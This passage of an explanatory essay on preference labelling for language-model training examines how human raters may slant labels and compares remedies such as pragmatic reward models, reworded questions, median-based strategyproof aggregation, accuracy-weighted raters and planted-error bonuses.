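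The other danger is that a pragmatic model overrides raters whom a developer has given authority over a question. In the earlier example, 20 strategic raters out of 100 gave the short answer its 52-to-48 win. A pragmatic model that recognized these raters could discount their labels entirely, and the long answer would win with 60% of the remainder. This correction recovers the truth if the developer wanted evidence about which answer is better, since labels from raters who want a particular outcome are weak evidence. But if the developer asked the raters to decide how the model should behave, wanting a particular outcome is a good reason to vote, and the correction discards 20 legitimate votes and overturns a majority.

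The reward model's estimates of each rater's agenda can override labels without anyone on the staff deciding to do so, and the developer may not notice. Coyne calls it *misattribution* when the public account of the raters' role doesn't match the pipeline. He warns that it can lead to "responsibility laundering", in which blame for harmful outputs seems to pass to the raters although the developer kept most of the control. He also worries that pipelines treat minority preferences as noise to average out. A pragmatic model could make that worse, because a sincere minority that labels consistently looks much like a campaign.

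### Checks against over-interpretation

A developer can test whether a pragmatic model finds purposes that raters really had by comparing its inferences with the raters' own stated reasons. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset for teaching language models to handle private information, shows that raters can give reasons while labeling. Along with each preference, its raters mark whether each answer leaks something sensitive or omits something relevant, describe the leak or omission, and explain their choice. *PrivacyAlign* uses these notes for training, but a developer running this test would collect them for a random sample of labels and withhold them from the reward model.

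The pragmatic model would then flag the labels in the sample that it classifies as teaching. Someone who hasn't seen these flags would sort the raters' written reasons by whether they mention what the model being trained should learn or how it usually behaves. If such reasons accompany 30% of the flagged labels and 10% of the others, the pragmatic model is detecting real intent to teach. About 60 reasons for flagged labels and 60 for unflagged ones would be enough to detect that difference, provided they came from different raters. If the two shares are equal, the pragmatic model is probably inferring intent that isn't there.

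Only the group comparison is informative, because a single rater's explanation is weak evidence. A fifth of the explanations in Wu's study described an answer the rater had rejected, and a strategic rater has a motive to hide her real reason. The separate marks help with this. If a rater marks only the long answer as leaking private information and still prefers it, she was either weighing something else or misreporting, and her written explanation may show which.

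The developer should also let the model fall back to the literal reading. In the sunlight example, a learner that considers literal and teaching raters equally likely scores −0.634 with a literal rater and −0.607 with a teaching one. It loses about 0.004 in either case, compared with 0.017 or 0.018 for a learner that commits to the wrong assumption. The difference is larger with pooled labels. When 60 of 100 literal raters pick the long answer, a learner that allows for either kind of workforce rates "literal, and values brevity too" about 220 times as probable as "teaching, and values only accuracy". The purely pragmatic learner favored the wrong conclusion by 12,000 to 1.

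This works so well because the example has only two hypotheses with fixed rewards. A neural reward model can fit its scores to either kind of rater, so the developer has to use an experiment with the raters to set the weight on the teaching model, and leave it at zero if their labels don't change. The developer should also fix the weight and the lead that raters expect before seeing which answers benefit, to avoid adjusting the mixture to get a preferred result.

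Finally, the developer should train a literal reward model on the same labels, then train one policy with it and another with the pragmatic model. New raters should choose between the two policies' answers to new prompts. Accuracy on new labels is the wrong measure, for the reason the counterexample gives. The developer should tell these raters, truthfully, that their choices won't train anything, so they have no model to teach or steer. The pragmatic model should replace the literal one only if its policy wins by a margin set in advance. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 independent choices. With 40 choices per rater and the intraclass correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, it takes roughly 2,300 choices from 58 raters.

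## Changing the questions, the aggregation or the pay instead

A developer who doesn't want to guess at raters' purposes can try to collect labels that can be taken literally. The developer can ask questions that give raters less reason to slant their answers, combine the labels so that raters gain nothing by exaggerating, or pay raters for accuracy. Milli and Dragan prove that a literal reward model has a better worst case than a pragmatic one, so these changes are worth trying first.

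### Teaching people the rule that the learner assumes

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn to label the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid rather than chatbot answers. The van loses at least one point per move unless it picks up a coin, gains 50 for reaching the destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers taught everyone these values first, so they knew what each participant was supposed to want.

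People could compare two routes by score or by regret. Under the *score rule*, the better route is the one that has earned more points so far. Under the *regret rule*, it is the one that loses less relative to the best possible play. Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. One route detours for a coin, scores −2 and ends seven moves away, so its best final score is −2 − 7 + 50 = 41. The other goes straight toward the destination, scores −3 and ends three moves away, so its best final score is −3 − 3 + 50 = 44. People would choose the detour under the score rule and the direct route under the regret rule.

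The researchers tried three ways of moving people toward a rule. The first was to display each route's score or regret without telling anyone to use it. The second was to train people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with feedback on practice pairs. The third was to change only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the score rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the regret rule. The table shows the share of choices that matched the rule.

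| Change | Rule | People with / without the change | Match without | Match with | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Score | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Score | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Score | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
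| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| New question | Score | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but developers can't do this for chatbot answers, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn. Part of the gain may also be due to a difference in the pairs each group labeled, since one route ended early in 46% of the score group's pairs but only 21% of the control group's.

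Training is more practical. Training in the score rule carried over to a new game about a spaceship, but training in the regret rule did not. People trained in the regret rule found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to calculate the quantity they had been taught. The trained groups also answered a reworded question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiments can't separate the effect of training from the effect of wording.

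The smaller effects are less certain than they appear in the table. The significance tests matched the groups pair by pair but did not account for each group's labels coming from only nine or ten people. If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier sample-size calculations, then with 50 labels per person the 95% interval is about −2 to 22 points for the 10.4-point gain from the new question and about −4 to 17 for the 6.6-point gain from training in the regret rule. The 21.8-point gain from training in the score rule is still clearly above zero, with an interval of 11 to 33.

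The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or for preferring a route that hit a sheep to one that didn't. They excluded 33 of 60 people in the experiment on wording. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 controls but only 1 of 11 people who had learned the regret rule, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

A final experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Three groups of ten people each answered a different question, which was either the usual one, the one about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this last question would make people judge where the van ended up. Neither new question moved people significantly toward its intended rule, but the "start with" question unintentionally moved them toward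 the regret rule. A developer who rewords a question should therefore pilot the new wording to see how it affects people's answers.

Learned rewards were usually better when raters followed a rule more closely, but not always. People trained in the score rule followed it far more closely than the controls did, yet a learner that assumed that rule did poorly with their labels. Most of their pairs showed two routes of equal length. Adding a point to every move doesn't change which of two such routes scores higher, but it can make driving around forever score higher than arriving. The learner did better when the researchers added 50 artificial labels for pairs in which only one route had reached the destination. A learner can therefore infer the wrong reward even from raters who follow the assumed rule perfectly, if the developer shows them the wrong pairs.

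### Whether instruction biases the labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people turn their values into choices without changing the values themselves. Their training taught people a way of choosing, not merely a better understanding of the point system. Better understanding alone should have made the trained groups match both rules better than the controls, but people trained in the score rule matched the regret rule less well than the controls did.

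However, the people trained in the score rule had not entirely accepted it. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the route with the higher score was better, their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). For people trained in the regret rule, the average was 6.3. The score group still followed its rule on three quarters of the pairs, so some of its members were probably acting as compliant raters. That did no harm in a game where the researchers had assigned the values, but it would if a developer wanted to learn the raters' own values.

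The risk depends on whether an instruction explains how the developer will read a label or tells raters what to value. "Judge only these two answers, and leave the model's general habits to the comment box" is the first kind. "Prefer the shorter answer when both are correct" is the second, and a developer who gives that instruction can no longer learn from the labels whether people like short answers. Some instructions are harder to classify. Telling raters to consider only immediate outcomes sounds like advice on how to label, but it also keeps any concern about later outcomes out of the labels.

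A developer can check for bias with the same head-to-head test used for a pragmatic model, but comparing a policy trained on labels from instructed raters with one trained on labels from uninstructed raters. If the instructions only made the labels easier to interpret, the policy trained with instructed raters should do at least as well as the other.

### Asking for the judgment and the wish separately

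"Which answer is better?" can mean better for this user or better for the model to learn from. A developer could instead ask two questions, "Which answer is better for the person who asked?" and "Which kind of answer should the model give more often?" There may be no published experiment testing this with people who compare chatbot answers, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels under different rules, because each set can contain information the other lacks. In their example, one set would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the other would show that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

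In the earlier example with 20 strategic raters out of 100, the long answer lost by 48 to 52 although everyone thought it slightly better. If all 100 answered both questions frankly, about 60 would say the long answer was better for the user, and about 48 would want the model to write more answers like it. A literal reward model fitted to the first set of answers would recover the true gap of 0.4. The 12 raters who answered the two questions differently would also show the developer how much of the disagreement is about the model's habits.

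The developer should choose which set to train on based on the raters' role. It should use the set from the first question if it wants evidence about the quality of answers, and the set from the second if it has given raters authority over the model's behavior.

Teaching raters have little reason to slant their answer to the first question if they trust that someone will read their answer to the second. Strategic raters will slant whichever answer they think trains the model, so the developer has to let both answers affect training and say so truthfully. Even then, a rater who wants to push the model as far as possible toward short responses would pick the short response both times. People also like to be consistent, so someone who has just called the long response better may be reluctant to say that the model should write short ones. Asking the questions in separate sessions would help,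 but raters would have to spend more time reading.

The developer can test whether the second question reduces steering by giving it to only half of the raters. If the long answer wins 48% of the first-question labels from raters who see one question and 60% from raters who see both, the second question has reduced steering in the first-question labels. Detecting that difference takes about 270 independent labels per group, or roughly 790 per group if 20 raters give 40 labels each with the same correlation of 0.05.

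### What a strategyproof method would guarantee

Changing how the developer combines labels can help even if raters remain determined to steer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is a theoretical paper that defines the goal precisely. Let J(π) be the average reward of what policy π writes, measured by one rater's own true values. A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever labels the others give,

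E[J(policy trained with her honest labels)] ≥ E[J(policy trained with any other labels from her)]

E is the average over the random errors in the rater's labels. Honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with her true values, so a rater who makes ordinary mistakes is still honest. A dishonest rater labels as if she had different values. If lying can never gain her more than a small amount ε, the method is ε-strategyproof. The Borda count fails this test, as shown by the two raters who put answer A last to help B.

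A single lying rater can do enormous damage. The paper proves this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that chooses the policy with the highest cautious estimate of average reward across raters. In a version of the proof with invented numbers, answers are scored on usefulness, humor and bullet points. Answer A scores 10 for usefulness and 0 for the rest. Answer B scores 0 for usefulness, 0.1 for humor and 10 for bullet points. Four raters give usefulness a weight of 1 and care about nothing else, a fifth rater gives humor a weight of 1, and nobody cares about bullet points.

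With honest labels, A is worth 4 × 10 = 40 to the group and B is worth 0.1, so the policy writes A. If the fifth rater instead labels as if bullet points had a weight of 5, she picks an answer with one extra bullet point 99% of the time, compared with 73% for a weight of 1. B then appears to be worth 50, so the policy writes B. The actual value to the group falls from 40 to 0.1, all of which goes to the fifth rater.

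This is a worst case. The lie works because the other four care only mildly about usefulness, so her claimed weight of 5 exceeds their combined weight of 4. If each of them had a weight of 2, A would be worth 80 and it would fail.

Raters can use a similar trick on methods that protect the worst-off rater. Suppose answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, and answer B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. A method that maximizes the lower value picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike the feature that only the second values, A appears to be worth 0 to her, and the method switches to B.

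### Why complete protection costs so much

The paper then proves that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total reward. The proof turns training into an election by giving each possible answer its own feature, so that raters can rank the answers in any order. It then applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. By this theorem, if a rule can elect any of three or more candidates and no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule must always elect the favorite of one fixed voter. Strategyproof rules that use chance can also pick that voter at random, or choose between two fixed candidates.

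An example with five raters shows how much a group can lose when the policy follows only one of them. Each rater has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to her and 0 to the other four. All five like a sixth answer almost as much as their favorite, at 0.99. Training the policy to write the sixth answer would give the group 4.95 in total. Following any one rater gives the group 1, about a fifth as much, and choosing that rater at random doesn't help. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers does no better if the sixth answer isn't one of them.

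Raters who mostly agree would lose much less, because any one of them would be a reasonable dictator. The theorem also assumes that raters could have any preferences, so a developer can avoid its result by ruling some preferences out, as the paper does with a median.

### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose five raters have the following weights on brevity, where a negative number means that the rater prefers long answers:

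| | Weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| The last rater exaggerates | −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The last rater wants short answers. If she claims a weight of 5 instead of 1, the mean rises above zero, and a policy trained on it would write short answers. The median, or middle number, stays at −0.5 however large her claim. She can move it only by claiming a weight below −0.5, which would take it further from what she wants. A claim of −0.7, for instance, would make the median −0.7.

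The paper's method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies this idea to every feature. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.) It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's own labels.
2. Put a margin of error around each rater's weights. The more she has labeled, the narrower the margin.
3. Take the median for each feature, for every combination of weights within those margins.
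4. Score each policy by the least favorable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

If the developer knew the raters' reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. With a limited number of labels, a small incentive to lie remains. Suppose a rater's true weight on brevity is 0.1. Her honest labels might by chance produce an estimate of −0.1, so she has some reason to exaggerate to make sure the estimate has the right sign. The paper proves that her gain from lying is at most a constant × κ × √(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of pairs she labels, and κ measures how poorly those pairs cover everything a policy might write. Halving this limit takes four times as many labels from her.

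A second theorem bounds how far the policy can fall short of the best one when every rater is honest. Part of this bound shrinks as the developer adds raters, but another part grows with k × √(d/n). If the developer doubles the number of raters, each rater has to label four times as many pairs to keep that second part constant, for eight times as many labels in total.

### What the median method assumes

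Most of the method's assumptions don't hold in chatbot training. One is that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features the developer already knows. The last layer of a language model could supply thousands of features, but 300 labeled pairs from one rater are too few to determine thousands of weights.

The policy must also be able to raise or lower each feature, on average, without affecting the others. This turns training into a set of separate votes, much like the "voting by issues" that makes honest labeling safe in the earlier theory. But a chatbot that gives more detail usually gives longer answers. If the raters' favorite level of detail requires a length they dislike, the developer can't choose detail and length by taking separate medians.

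A median also doesn't reflect how much people care. Suppose 70% of raters give brevity a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 5. The mean is 1.43 but the median is −0.1, so the method would train the policy to write long answers, which the majority barely prefers and the minority strongly dislikes. Low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant would lose in the same way. The paper's proof relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of raters grows. This happens when weights are spread symmetrically around the mean, but in this example the gap stays at 1.53 however many raters there are. The guarantee of reaching the best policy therefore seems to need a further assumption about the raters.

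Finally, the guarantee covers only a rater acting alone. Three of the five raters above could set the median to any weight up to 5 by agreeing to claim that weight.

### Giving more weight to accurate raters

A median treats the most and least accurate raters alike. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, propose a method that learns whom to trust. In their main example, a navigation app asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is right, and sensors in the road later supply the answer. Each driver reports a probability instead of just picking a side. The platform trains its language model on a weighted average of the reports, then updates each driver's weight:

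new weight = old weight × (1 − α × (report − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if the first statement was right and 0 if it wasn't, and α determines how quickly weights fall. When the platform asks several questions at once, it averages the squared errors.

The exact formula matters, because many reasonable-looking ones reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan describe a rule that gives a rater a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose she believes the first statement with probability 0.6. If she reports 0.6, she gets a weight of 0.5 when it turns out to be right and nothing when it doesn't, for an average of 0.3. If she reports 0.8, her average is 0.6. Under the squared-error rule, reporting 0.6 costs her an average error of

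0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Reporting 0.8 raises the rater's expected error to 0.28, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.40. Reporting her true belief always gives the lowest expected error, and so keeps her expected weight as high as possible.

Hao and Duan show that two common alternatives lack this property. The first estimates reliability from raters' agreement with the consensus, so raters gain by copying the majority. The second, Hedge, multiplies a rater's weight by exp(−η × squared error). With η = 1, a rater who believes the probability is 0.6 would do best to report just under 0.7. They also show that taking the median never identifies which raters are accurate, even when everyone is honest.

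They prove that over T rounds with N raters, the platform's total error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 3√(T × ln N / 2). The bound on the excess per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but slowly. With 50 raters and weekly rounds, it is still 0.42 after 100 weeks. The platform could guarantee an excess of at most 0.25 by ignoring the raters and always predicting 0.5, and the theorem improves on that only after more than five years. Differences between real raters may show up much faster than in this worst case.

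The proof assumes that raters want as much weight as possible, or the pay that comes with it. This is plausible for many raters. Hao and Duan cite research in which a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers lied on screening questions to get better-paid tasks. But a strategic rater wants influence in order to use it. She could build up a large weight by reporting honestly on traffic, where her reports will be checked against sensor data, and then slant her labels on political questions, where they won't be checked. A developer should keep separate weights for separate subjects, and should use this method only where it can later find out the right answer, although preference labels matter most where it can't.

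### Paying raters to check

Paying raters can also make them more careful, but the usual way of paying for accuracy works badly when an AI assistant suggests the labels. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study a rater who can accept the assistant's suggestion or spend effort checking it. If the assistant is nearly always right, she earns nearly as much by accepting every suggestion as by checking them.

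Suppose the assistant is wrong with probability p, and a rater who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a mistake with probability e. The effort costs her e²/2, and she earns R for each correct label. Her best effort is then R × p. To get an effort of 0.5 from her, the developer has to pay R = 0.5/p:

| Assistant's error rate | Pay per correct label | Average bonus per label with planted errors |
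|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.25 |

The effort itself costs the rater only 0.125. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit under any rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for matching known answers to test questions or agreeing with other raters, though a better formula might slow the growth.

Their solution is to plant errors. On a random 5% of tasks, say, the assistant deliberately suggests a wrong label, and the rater earns a bonus of 10 if she corrects it. Her best effort is now 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the assistant's usual error rate. She catches half of the planted errors, so the bonus costs 0.25 per label on average. The developer can plant errors by altering the assistant's suggestions or by reusing its past mistakes. Tasks with planted errors have to look like ordinary tasks, because a rater who can spot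 them will check only those.

Paying bonuses for correcting planted errors makes labels less noisy without making them more honest. The rater in this model cares about money and effort but not about how the trained AI behaves. A strategic rater who does care could correct every planted error, collect the bonuses and slant the remaining labels. Planted errors also require a right answer, so they suit a pair in which one response gets a drug dosage wrong but not a pair that differs in tone. If the developer pays raters to match its own choices on tone, they have a reason to report its preferences instead of their own.

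Payments can in principle discourage steering directly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions other researchers' attempts to adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges each participant for the loss her report causes the others. Suppose four raters together value answer A at $3 more than B, and a fifth values B at $1 more than A. If the fifth claims to value B at $4 more, B wins, but she pays $3 for an outcome worth $1 to her. The rule requires raters to state their preferences in dollars and sometimes to pay for their influence, which is hard to imagine in a contract for labeling work.

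### Choosing a remedy

The remedies suit different kinds of rater, so a developer should first find out which kind it has. Some remedies also interfere with one another. If a developer pays raters for matching its own labels and then takes the median of their reported values, the result will reliably estimate what raters think the developer wants, rather than what they value themselves. Asking separate questions is the easiest place to start, because it needs no new training method and leaves the original judgments available for a reward model that takes them literally.

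| Remedy | Raters it handles | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions or training for raters | Teaching raters, and literal raters who misunderstand the question | More reading time per pair; training roughly doubled the length of a session in the grid experiments | Raters become compliant, or the wording moves them in an unintended direction |
| Median of each rater's fitted values | A strategic rater who exaggerates alone | A separate model for each rater, and enough labels from each to fit it | Groups coordinate, minorities with strong preferences lose, or features can't vary separately |
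| Weight or pay for checked accuracy | Careless raters, and raters who want money or status | Known answers, bonuses and planted errors | Strategic raters earn trust on checked questions and use it on unchecked ones; on matters of taste, raters copy the developer |
| Pragmatic reward model | Teaching raters, and strategic raters whose aims the developer knows | Experiments on raters, and several reward models or extra data about each rater | Over-interpretation, which can reverse a ranking that literal raters got right |
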